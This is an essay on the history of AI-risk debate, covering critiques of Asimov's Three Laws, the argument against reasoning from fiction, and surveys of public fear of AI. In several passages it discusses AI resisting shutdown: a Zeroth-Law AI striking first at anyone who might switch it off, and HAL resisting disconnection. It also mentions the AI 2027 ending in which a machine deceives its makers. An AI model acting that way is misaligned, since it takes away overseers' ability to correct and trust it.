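Serious discussion of the laws began long before the Singularity Institute campaigned against them. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for an engineering magazine, Clarke (1993) examined their implications for information technology. The Extropians discussed them on their mailing list in November 1999, when Ross F. wrote in *Asimov Laws* that he expected one big AI spread over many computers, not many separate ones.

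The institute saw an opportunity in the film *I, Robot*, which took its name from Asimov's 1950 collection and opened in the United States on 16 July 2004. That May, the institute announced a website campaign and asked for volunteers. In *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), it presented Asimov as an ally, saying it hoped to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws".

The institute's executive director launched the site the day before the film opened. Emerson (2004), *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, said that people often took the laws seriously as a guide for future AI, and asked whether they were reasonable. Emerson called the film's constraints on robots "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking" as an approach to moral AI. The site was to have articles, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list on AI, brain science and nanotechnology. Michael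 Anissimov, the advocacy director, admitted that AI had a history of false starts but thought that growing computing power and knowledge of the brain would very likely produce it eventually.

Anders Sandberg, from the Extropians list, warned in an article against trusting simplicity unconditionally. Another contributor, Gordon Worley, argued that the laws would oppress robots. A Finnish blog, *Tuulimyllyt päreiksi* (2004), quoted Sandberg, Anissimov, and the novelist Greg Bear, who wondered whether the Ten Commandments were just a wordy expansion of the Three Laws.

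Most of the campaign's early publicity came from websites that republished its own announcement rather than reporting on it independently. Boing Boing ran a note from Emerson (2004) on the day the film opened, and the Foresight Institute posted nearly the same words from him in *Singularity Institute on 3 Laws*. He also sent them to Slashdot, which ran them above a reader's film review in *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* (tyleremerson and Carr).

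Several Slashdot readers answered that Asimov had spent his career showing that the laws fail. One replied that plenty of people still treated them as real laws and had never read the stories. A reader who had worked for an industrial robot company said that engineers swapped the Second and Third Laws because customers often gave orders that would make a robot damage itself. Freezing was also a less serious fault than moving unexpectedly, because it was much less likely to hurt anyone.

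The film had already shown audiences the campaign's simplest point, that the laws can fail. Its central computer concludes from the laws that it must take control of humanity to protect people. It was much harder to explain what should replace the laws.

### The institute's objections and its alternative

*Asimov Laws* (2004), a short entry on the website Accelerating Future, set out the objections common in the institute's circle. People understand words such as "harm" and "human" so easily that they seem like basic units, but a machine would need a vast amount of knowledge even to approximate their meaning. The laws also treat the machine as an opponent to be restrained, as if making an AI friendly were like forcing a person to behave. And they don't allow for a machine that becomes a moral agent, perhaps a kinder one than its makers.

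The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made the same complaint about an adversarial machine in a slide titled *Asimov's Laws in 1942*. He noted that laws are always ambiguous and need judges, and that nobody should want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

The Extropians also looked for loopholes in the Three Laws in May 2004. Mike Lorrey suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might decide it was no longer a robot but a god, and therefore exempt. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, thought this loophole could easily be closed by having each machine's rule refer to "this unit" instead of "a robot". He was more worried by the "Zeroth Law" of Asimov's later stories, which puts the good of humanity above that of any individual. An AI that believed switching it off would be among the greatest possible harms to humanity could use this law to justify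 acting first against anyone who might do so.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily make robots safer. One Slashdot reader argued that smarter robots would be safer because they could foresee more dangers. Another replied that in Asimov's stories the smarter robots are likelier to put humanity above individual people. Both could be right, since a robot that foresees more dangers will cause fewer accidents but also find more reasons to overrule individual people.

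The Singularity Institute intended Friendly AI to avoid a conflict between what a machine wants and the rules imposed on it. In the design that Yudkowsky published in 2001, the machine would want to behave well, so it would have no reason to look for loopholes. "Harm" is no easier to define in a goal than in a law, but his machine would at least treat its programmers' definition as open to correction, which the Three Laws do not allow.

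Seven years after the campaign, a LessWrong member asked *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* The member had skimmed Yudkowsky's major articles without finding the rebuttal, so the campaign's website had evidently not become the standard place to look. One answer was that a machine built to maximise some quantity would treat any limiting rule as an obstacle. That is true if the rule is separate from the machine's goal, but a machine whose goal includes the rule has no reason to evade it. It will still pursue whatever the programmers actually wrote, including their mistakes.

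### What five researchers told McCauley

McCauley wanted to know whether robot builders had ever considered the laws as engineering. In about 2006 he sent what he called a handful of emails to researchers he had met or whose papers he knew, and published five replies. The replies show what kinds of objections experts had, but the sample was too small and selective to show how common each one was.

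Most of the objections were about what the laws' terms mean. James Kuffner, of Carnegie Mellon University, asked how he was supposed to encode "come to harm" in a computer. Doug Blank, of Bryn Mawr College, pointed out that most robots could not even recognise a person as a person, which was the easiest part of applying the laws. A robot would also have to understand harm and intentions, and predict what would happen if it acted differently. Blank also saw no good place to put the laws. A robot clever enough to understand them would follow spoken rules about as well as people do, and engineers who tried to wire the laws in wouldn't know the internal language of the robot's brain.

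David Bourne of Carnegie Mellon thought a robot should look before it moves its arm. But looking is also an action that may have consequences, so the robot could keep checking forever without being certain. He thought the Third Law ranked too low, because people make so many programming mistakes that a machine should question orders that would damage it. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California wrote that every roboticist knew the laws but nobody took them seriously enough to put them in a textbook. Safety software was complex and spread throughout the system, but she thought the spirit of the laws was very much alive.

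Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, also found the laws vague. A parent who grabs a child to keep it out of danger is doing right, but a stranger who does the same might be doing harm. What harms one person may also benefit another, and the laws give no way to weigh the two. His main objection was that the laws were unethical. He saw no reason for a robot to live under different moral laws from people if it was as intelligent as a person and had friends and dependants.

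Sloman also expected more intelligent machines to behave better than people, because they would have better goals. Yudkowsky had made a similar assumption in the 1990s and later abandoned it. McCauley's view was closer to Sloman's. In a 2007 paper, he discussed the replies, argued against the idea of a robot rebellion and called on people to take personal responsibility.

Some of the technical objections are weaker now. AI systems can recognise people in pictures and discuss whether an act would hurt them, and developers train language models partly on principles written in plain English. Sloman's difficulty remains, because knowing what "harm" means does not settle whose harm counts for more.

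### Anderson's argument from "The Bicentennial Man"

The philosopher Susan Anderson helped found the field of machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* defines the field as giving machines ethical principles, or a way to discover how to resolve the dilemmas they meet. This differs from the ethics of people who use machines. Once people understood the subject, they often told Susan Anderson that Asimov had already supplied the ideal rules.

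Anderson's *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, a paper for a 2005 symposium, uses one of Asimov's own stories. In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot called Andrew earns money from his carvings, wins his freedom in court and wants people to accept him as human. Some bullies order him to take off his clothes and dismantle himself. He has to obey because of the Second Law, and he can't fight back because he might hurt them. He is saved only because a human friend arrives.

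Anderson argued that the laws are unsatisfactory whether or not a robot has moral standing, meaning that its interests count in their own right:

1. If a robot like Andrew has moral standing, the laws wrongly make him a slave.
2. If he doesn't, the laws still let people mistreat something that resembles a human, and this may lead them to mistreat humans too.

To support the first claim, she went through the qualities that philosophers have proposed as the basis of moral standing, such as the ability to suffer, self-awareness and the ability to want the right in question. Andrew, as Asimov wrote him, has most of them. She accepted that it would be very hard to show that a real robot had any of them, since a sceptic could always say that somebody had programmed it to act that way.

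The second claim comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people have no direct duties to animals but that cruelty to animals makes people callous towards each other. Whether mistreating robots has the same effect is a question of fact, and Anderson's example, in which the bullies go on to insult Andrew's rescuer, can't settle it because it is fictional. Her argument also counts mainly against unlimited obedience. A law that allowed robots to refuse pointless or abusive orders would answer much of it without changing the First Law.

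Anderson recommended starting with machines that only advise people, because an adviser's moral status doesn't matter. She and her colleagues had begun with a program for health care workers. Like the philosopher W. D. Ross, she preferred several duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. Ross had no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, and she hoped a machine could learn one from experts' judgements about individual cases. Her approach weighs the duties against each other, whereas Asimov's wording puts the laws in a fixed order, but it still depends on experts agreeing.

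### Laws for the people behind the robots

Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, thought the debate had put responsibility in the wrong place. In *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009), they argued that Asimov's First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. But courts treat robots as products, so after an accident people will look for whoever built the robot, set it up or failed to stop it. They proposed three alternative laws.

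| Asimov's robots must | Murphy and Woods's alternative | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Not harm people | People may not deploy a robot unless it and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards | The duty falls on people |
| Obey people | A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles | It can ignore a hacker, or ask for a superior's confirmation |
| Protect themselves | A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly | People can take over without a dangerous gap |

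Murphy and Woods had practical failures in mind. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permissions, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. With bomb-squad robots, a distant operator working with a time delay often had to make all the safety decisions. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to stop a robot from making dangerous moves, but the extra sensors cost money, and customers were too confident that nothing would go wrong.

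In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, the political scientist Singer (2009) reached a similar conclusion from the military's use of robots. Armed forces paid for machines that could kill, would not take orders from just anyone and had no instinct for survival, nearly the opposite of what the three laws require. He asked where the code of ethics was for the people who decide what to build.

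In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), Murphy reported that hate mail had already begun to arrive. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) later raised a more serious objection, that both Asimov's laws and the alternative laws assume a robot can make moral decisions. This objection is unfair to the first alternative law, which is addressed to people, but is stronger against the other two. All three alternative laws are practical for a hospital or a bomb squad, where somebody is clearly in charge. They help much less against the danger that worried Yudkowsky, a machine that its makers can no longer correct.

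### A convenient opponent

Anderson, Singer, and Murphy and Woods all opened by stating Asimov's laws and then explained what was wrong with them. The laws are short and familiar, and a reader can grasp a counterexample quickly. Some people also took the laws seriously, though mostly outside the laboratories. The novelist Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, wrote that readers of one of his books kept telling him they thought the laws were guiding AI research. Thirty years later, Bartneck still heard from journalists and policymakers that Asimov had solved the problem.

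Asimov's laws were a convenient reference for the Singularity Institute, but they had the drawback of focusing debate on robots with metal bodies and owners who give them orders. The institute feared a program that might have no body and could improve itself beyond anyone's control. In their article, Murphy and Woods described 3 Laws Unsafe as an effort to correct public expectations of robots, without mentioning superintelligence. In a later set of interviews carried by Gizmodo Australia, one expert considered it largely irrelevant whether robots would exist for a decade or two before people had to deal with superintelligence.

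Starting from a list of rules also invites people to ask for a better list. In the *Guardian*, for example, Alan Finkel proposed three laws for AI modelled on Asimov's, according to AInauten's *One of science fiction's greatest writers warned us about a AI*. AInauten objects that such laws work in fiction because the author writes the difficult cases.

Refuting the laws also did not show that the institute's own answer was right. Sloman, and Murphy and Woods, rejected the laws too, but Sloman concluded that intelligent robots should live under the same ethics as people, while Murphy and Woods called for stricter professional standards. The criticisms on the 3 Laws Unsafe website, even if all correct, give no reason to expect an intelligence explosion or to think that Friendly AI would survive one.

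## The argument against reasoning from fiction

In 2004 the Singularity Institute used a Hollywood film to draw attention to its 3 Laws Unsafe campaign. Three years later, Yudkowsky was telling people who cited films in reply to him that this was a fallacy. Part of the reasoning behind this objection came from a man who wrote science fiction. It was an odd position for this community to adopt, since many of its members had grown up reading Asimov, Clarke and Vinge, and some had joined because of a novel.

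### Good-story bias

Most of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asked what would follow if this fiction shaped their sense of which futures are realistic. Futures that make good stories would seem more believable because they would be more familiar. He called this good-story bias.

As an example, he asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off monsters or robot warriors. But it wouldn't be much fun to watch, so few people film it, and audiences may dismiss it as far-fetched. He proposed lowering one's confidence in dramatic possibilities and raising it in boring ones. This gives more weight to the kinds of extinction that are hard to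 sell as stories, and he thought it might also raise the estimate of the total risk.

He was right to say only "might", because the most boring future is one in which nothing of the kind happens. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology can use good-story bias against Bostrom's own scenario, in which a superintelligence with badly chosen goals takes over the world, because that also makes a good story. Knowing about the bias gives people a reason to distrust their intuition about a scenario, but no way to work out how likely the scenario is.

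Bostrom also offered the influence of films only as a supposition, and he called the psychology of risk perception "an active but rather messy field". Some storytellers do write about extinction. Bostrom's references include Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which fallout from a nuclear war kills everyone. But the plot follows the characters through the months when they know the fallout is coming.

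### What a novelist has to leave out

In December 2006 Hanson published a post on the subject, "Biases of Science Fiction", on Overcoming Bias. Most of it was a passage from 1990 by John Cramer, a physicist who also wrote science fiction. Cramer thought that good storytelling and accurate prophecy were basically incompatible. A technology that is too powerful spoils the suspense. The future has to stay recognisable or readers get lost, so authors mostly extend the present and make few radical changes. They follow a small group of characters, although real revolutions involve thousands of key people. Authors also can't write characters much more intelligent than themselves, which was the problem Vinge had run into in the 1960s.

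Bostrom worried that stories make people expect too much drama, while Cramer's list implies that they make people expect too little change. Both may be true, since a film about a robot war can exaggerate the fighting and understate what the machines could do. Correcting for fiction therefore requires knowing which feature of a story to correct and by how much. Hanson said he would love to see a more detailed analysis.

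*Not just for fiction* (2007), a post on another blog, quotes an admission on Overcoming Bias that its writers surely fail in many ways to stop fiction from influencing their beliefs, because "the task is just too hard".

### Why a story is not a forecast

LessWrong traces the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" to a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He set out the reasoning in October 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nobody was claiming that these stories were true, so he had to explain why it was wrong to start from them.

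He began with the difference between storytelling and forecasting, citing Bostrom and Hanson. But he thought correcting for particular distortions was not enough, because a story does not assign probabilities to its events. To show this, he wrote a parody whose hero boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of being a black disc from Stonehenge. The remaining 5 per cent covers outcomes too minor to list. A character can be ignorant, but the author has to decide what happens, down to the colour of somebody's earrings. People then refer to all these decisions by a short title, which makes them sound like one idea.

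Yudkowsky put the cost of this in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. He treated the claim that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition. That means prior odds of 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>, where 2<sup>100</sup> is about 1.3 million trillion trillion. If 98 bits of evidence arrive, the odds become

(1 / 2<sup>100</sup>) × 2<sup>98</sup> = 1 / 2<sup>2</sup> = 1/4

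Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20 per cent. Five more bits of evidence would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent, and ten bits instead of five would raise them to 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the claim worth considering. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* behaves as if they already had those 98 bits.

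The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and the actual number depends on how much detail the speaker means to claim. "Machines will overpower people" starts out far more probable than "machines will keep people in capsules", and most people who mention *The Matrix* probably mean something closer to the first claim.

A simpler calculation leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. Details in a well-made story often support one another, which raises the chance that all of them are right. If nine of them always came true whenever the tenth did, the whole scenario would be 80 per cent likely. But a scenario can never be more likely than its least likely detail, however convincing the added details make it feel.

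### The chapter on cognitive biases

Yudkowsky gives his fullest evidence that people misjudge such combinations in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The book appeared in 2008, but he had a draft of the chapter ready by the end of August 2006, before Hanson's post and more than a year before his own post.

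He described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who told 88 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination. Eighty-nine per cent of the students ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake in the early 1980s. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a significantly higher estimate for a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

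In a third study, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the complete trip. The narrowest policy was the easiest to picture, and they offered more than twice as much for it as for the complete trip, which included the flight home.

Yudkowsky thought governments could make the same error. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had complained that the United States was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while neglecting emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Schneier (2009), in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, later explained how hiring novelists to invent threats could make this worse. People think of the significant threats first. If pushed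 for more, they come up with improbable ones, which are the easiest to remember because they come last.

The same reasoning applies to comforting stories. Yudkowsky's example was an assurance that a United Nations commission would develop nanotechnology first, stop it from spreading, and keep control until somebody had built a complete defence. Each extra detail may make the story sound more reassuring, but it also makes the story less likely to come true.

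He also pointed out that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 52 per cent. He counted human extinction as such a case because any one of many causes would be enough. His own argument about AI is partly the opposite, since several steps must all be true. Four independent steps at 80 per cent each would give about 41 per cent. That would still be alarming, but a reader persuaded by each step in turn might not notice how much lower the combined probability is.

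### Setting the terms of a debate

In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky turned from probability to framing. He likened an AI researcher who has to begin by refuting *The Terminator* to a gun-rights advocate whom a host introduces as a "shooting freak". *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies and a long struggle, so people ask who will win and who should. They don't ask how many kinds of mind engineers could build, how much depends on the starting conditions, or whether anybody is working on the problem. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. One reader replied that the answer was simply no.

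Yudkowsky contrasted the robot armies with his preferred picture of a superintelligence "snapping nanotechnological fingers", but that image sets the terms of a debate just as firmly and owes something to novels such as *Blood Music*. A familiar film can also make a fair point quickly. Anyone who has seen HAL resist disconnection already understands why a machine might not want to be switched off.

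He thought viewers remember the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as if the nuclear war in the story had happened on another planet. They didn't take the films as prophecy, since they didn't hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war. But when he asked them to suppose that somebody builds a very clever AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Similarly, someone who has seen the Borg in *Star Trek* may expect anyone with a computer link in their brain to be cold and to walk heavily.

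Yudkowsky caught himself reasoning from fiction too. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody argued that Vinge did not expect brain-computer links to add much intelligence, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realized that he was arguing about Tunç as if he were real. The only fact was that Vinge had chosen to portray him that way, for reasons that may or may not have had anything to do with his forecasts. Yudkowsky had named the fallacy four years earlier and still committed it, so knowing about it evidently offers little protection.

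### Whether films change what people believe

Yudkowsky supported his claim about films with research on priming, in which brief exposure to a word affects later judgements. He reasoned that if one word could do that, a two-hour film must do far more damage. This was weak evidence even in 2007, because viewers know they are watching a film, and it is weaker now that psychologists have failed to reproduce several well-known priming experiments.

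Research on stories is more relevant. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled studies of how factual and fictional narratives affect audiences. Across 37 results on beliefs, from 7,376 people, the average correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with its message was 0.17. That correlation accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in belief between people. The effect is real but small, though repeated exposure to similar stories might have a larger one.

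Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to AI in a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots". People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, because people who already fear such machines may choose or remember those films. Young and Carpenter also reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking about weapons, and the reminder strengthened the link among the heaviest viewers. That is better evidence of an effect, but it concerns what people have in mind when they answer a survey, not how they formed their views.

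*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. It described eight things that AI might do and asked whether respondents had heard of each in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
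| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Be preferable to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Be the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The ideas that more people had heard of were generally the ones that more people thought likely, with a correlation of about 0.82 across the eight rows. This could be because hearing about an idea makes it more believable, or because journalists and novelists write more about things that already seem likely. The wording also matters, because the survey offered easier lives and smarter weapons as modest improvements but immortality and perfect friendship as extremes, which are harder to believe.

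The survey contains very little direct evidence about fiction. Fourteen respondents mentioned it, and every title they named was a film or television series. *A.I.* had six mentions and *The Terminator* two. Cave and colleagues considered the mentions too few to draw conclusions from. A quarter of those who explained AI in their own words mentioned robots, which the researchers attributed partly to the way films portray AI. Fewer women than men had heard of AI becoming more powerful than people (39 against 48 per cent), and the researchers suggested that this might be because science fiction had long been aimed at teenage boys.

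Another result is harder to explain by media exposure alone. Only 39 per cent of people in the lower social grades had heard the idea that AI might become more powerful than people, compared with 47 per cent in the higher grades. This surprised the researchers, because tabloid newspapers often illustrate even harmless stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

More recent surveys measure opinion better than they explain it. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 15 scenarios each, drawn at random from 71 that ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Experts generally rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Films may not explain the public's greater fear, since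 experts watch them too and have professional reasons to think well of AI. Brauner and colleagues also mention a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another that linked fear of AI to neuroticism. Neither finding suggests that the fear comes mainly from ignorance and science fiction films.

Euronews (2026) reported in May on a King's College London survey in which four in ten respondents said that AI had more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy, who co-wrote it, said that people were watching AI with more fear than excitement and were worried about jobs, especially entry-level ones. In the earlier British survey, the idea that was best known and worried people most also involved jobs. Robots in films are much more likely to shoot people than to take their jobs, so if films determined what people feared, one would expect violent robots to worry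 them more than unemployment.

### The charge of convenience

In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (January 2008), the critic Dale Carrico published Fehlinger's complaint about the new rule. Fehlinger said that some of the same people had argued the opposite ten years earlier. He suspected sour grapes, because the leading science fiction authors had not taken the futurists as seriously as they had expected.

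Carrico added two suspicions. The first was that people who have waited years for moonbases and immortality pills eventually lose interest in stories about them. The second was that popular futurists were competing with novelists for readers. He thought the futurists mostly wrote worse, producing science fiction without characters or plot and trying to pass it off as social science.

Yudkowsky replied briefly that the actual argument was in his post, which considered the usual case for using fiction to help visualise the future. He was right that a motive doesn't refute an argument, but his approach had changed, as Fehlinger said. In 1998 he had proposed that the Extropians debate the models in *True Names* and *Blood Music*, though he then listed the real questions that such a debate would depend on.

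The dates offer little support for the charge of sour grapes. Bostrom described good-story bias in 2002 and Yudkowsky gave his talk in 2003, well before Egan's *Zendegi* or Stross's essay against the Singularity. Fehlinger may have noticed an earlier coolness among novelists, but he didn't name any.

Carrico and Yudkowsky also agreed on more than either acknowledged. Carrico admired the futurist Jamais Cascio for always offering several scenarios and never presenting one as a prediction. Yudkowsky objected to stories mainly because an author can tell only one future at a time.

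### Fiction as a source of ideas

A better defence of fiction is that it suggests possibilities that people would otherwise miss. *Science fiction scenarios and public engagement with science* (2010) summarises a version of this defence by the scholars Miller and Bennett. Political planners usually look a short way ahead and extend current trends. Science fiction authors imagine several major changes at once, which can wake people from "technological somnambulism", the political theorist Langdon Winner's term for sleepwalking through technical change. Readers may then realise that a development isn't inevitable and that they could choose another.

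Yudkowsky said the most damaging effect of borrowed stories is that people stop using their own imaginations, because remembered plots come to mind first. Stories could also expand the imagination, depending on the reader. Someone who knows only one story about AI may be stuck with it, but knowing fifty that contradict each other gives a reader more to choose from.

His arithmetic creates a difficulty for both sides. If nearly all the work is in finding a hypothesis worth considering, a novelist who finds a good one has done most of it, and calling fiction "only a source of ideas" credits it with a great deal. Whether novelists do this depends on how they choose their plots. Suppose an author is ten times as likely to write about a development that will happen as about an equally exciting one that won't. The story then provides about 3.3 bits of evidence, which is useful but far short of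 98. If the author cares only about excitement, it provides none. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he said that Vinge's choices deserved an appropriate weight.

Successful predictions are a poor guide to how well novelists predict the future. A reader in the discussion *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?* pointed out that people overvalue science fiction because they remember the authors who got something right, such as Jules Verne on the time it takes to reach the Moon and Clarke on communications satellites. Judging the whole genre would also require counting the thousands of stories whose predictions did not come true.

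The safest approach is to take the idea from a story and then argue for it separately. Good did this in 1965 when he responded to the fictional machine that refuses to design its successor. The strength of his reply does not depend on the story.

### Yudkowsky's own stories

Yudkowsky went on writing fiction after 2007 and soon noticed its effect on him. In *Eutopia is Scary*, from January 2009, he described inventing a good future in which he personally would feel out of place. He included any arguably good idea he thought of that offended him. People in this world hid their textbooks and considered it rude to discuss science in public, just as it is rude to give away the ending of a film. He then began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea, although he had learned nothing new about schools or textbooks. He may simply have considered the idea properly for the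 first time, but he was wary enough to say that he had to make an effort to resist the world's appeal, and that picturing a better future in too much detail was probably unwise.

A few weeks later he serialised the novella *Three Worlds Collide* on Overcoming Bias. In it, a human starship meets two alien species. One eats most of its own children and considers this the essence of goodness. The other, far more powerful, wants to abolish all suffering, including human suffering, whether or not people agree. Yudkowsky wrote two endings, one in which humanity accepts the change and one in which the crew sacrifice a star system to prevent it.

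One anonymous reader said that the story had made them agree with Yudkowsky more, and that this seemed a sign of manipulation rather than reason. Yudkowsky defended moral argument in fiction in a follow-up post on 9 February 2009. The novella does not break the rule he had set, because it makes no forecast. Readers can consider whether people should give up pain in exchange for happiness even if they don't believe the aliens who ask this exist. But a reader could also come away thinking that minds with such different values are common in the universe, and the story is not evidence of that.

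Eliezer Yudkowsky's online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010–2015) used a wizard school to teach scientific thinking and brought many readers to LessWrong. The community still used novels to recruit, though it had stopped accepting them as evidence.

Yudkowsky came closer to breaking his own rule in "On Fleshling Safety" (2025), which he described as non-fiction with a frame of fictional dialogue. Two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names play on those of two inventors in Lem's stories, argue about whether the soft creatures on a distant planet could be dangerous. Klurl thinks they could and gives examples of what such creatures might be like, but Trapaucius dismisses him. When they reach the planet, which is Earth, they find something very like Klurl's examples.

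One reader called this cheating because the author had decided what the robots would find, so Klurl's success made his side of a real dispute look stronger than the arguments justified. The reader compared it to a story in which somebody prays and wins the lottery, which would mislead people about prayer even though prayers and lottery wins both exist.

Another reader defended the dialogue. Klurl's examples describe humans, who are real, and Klurl says several times that he can't predict exactly what they will find. On this view, a story is fair if its outcome is typical, as in a story about someone who takes a woodworking class and then builds a table.

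That test is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what is typical, and nobody knows how newly created minds typically turn out. Readers will therefore find the ending fair or rigged depending on whether they share Yudkowsky's expectations. They can judge the two robots' arguments on their merits. Only the arrival at the planet adds fictional evidence, and Yudkowsky could have left it out.

### AI 2027

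In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the most widely read AI scenario of recent years. It is also a story, told month by month, about an invented company whose systems take over AI research. It has two endings. In one the machines eventually kill everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

The scenario has the fault that Yudkowsky described in 2007, because each ending follows a single course of events through many details. Its authors tried to make up for this by publishing their probability estimates separately. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median date for such systems to arrive was 2028, and other authors expected them later still. The title names a year that they thought plausible, but many readers probably took it as their prediction.

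Unlike a novel, *AI 2027* also made predictions that its authors agreed to check. In early 2026 they graded those for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take about three. Publishing this correction gives readers a reason to treat the scenario as a forecast rather than as fiction.

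The grades cover only the near future, where the authors were mostly extending trends they could already measure. The authors also graded their own work, although anyone can compare the dates. In the part of the story where everyone dies, a machine deceives its makers, and a good score on the speed of progress in 2025 is very little evidence of whether one would.

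## The charge that AI risk is science fiction or religion

Part of *AI 2027* was openly a story. Critics also called the Singularity community's nonfiction arguments science fiction, and some called its hopes a religion. Members of the Extropians list had joked about their resemblance to a religion long before most outsiders had heard of them.

Crosby's *A Protestation of Faith*, a mock creed posted to the list in November 1996, professed belief in "the Singularity Allmighty" and looked forward to "the insurrection of uploads". Another member, Lyle, wrote in earnest that whoever brought about the Singularity would know that the idea "has its roots in the Bible". Someone else warned that the concept could easily lead to cultishness and passivity.

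Yudkowsky replied on 2 December, denying that he took his views from "the tradition of the Apocalypse" and giving a personal reason for them. While on Prozac, he had spent days on a small program that kept crashing. After recovering, he fixed and simplified it in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. He also rejected the charge of passivity, since he wanted people to build minds smarter than their own as soon as possible.

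But he then told members that every argument against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind". This reasoning could be used to dismiss good objections as easily as bad ones, and it would undermine his own arguments too. He also divided problems into those that people had to solve before the Singularity and those they could leave to the Powers. He put the question of whether the Powers would be ethical in the second group, but began working on it himself four years later.

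### The Rapture for nerds

Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, when Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Calling the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds" suggests that programmers have invented their own version, with mind uploading in place of ascension.

The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" goes back at least to *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod, whose heroine mocks people who have made themselves posthuman. Shalizi quoted it in a delighted review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999). MacLeod probably didn't invent it. Stross recalled him saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, in an online discussion with readers titled *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb 2012), and MacLeod has also denied coining it. Journalists nevertheless credited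 him, and his novel did much to spread it. Stross and the novelist Cory Doctorow took the title of their 2012 comic novel from it.

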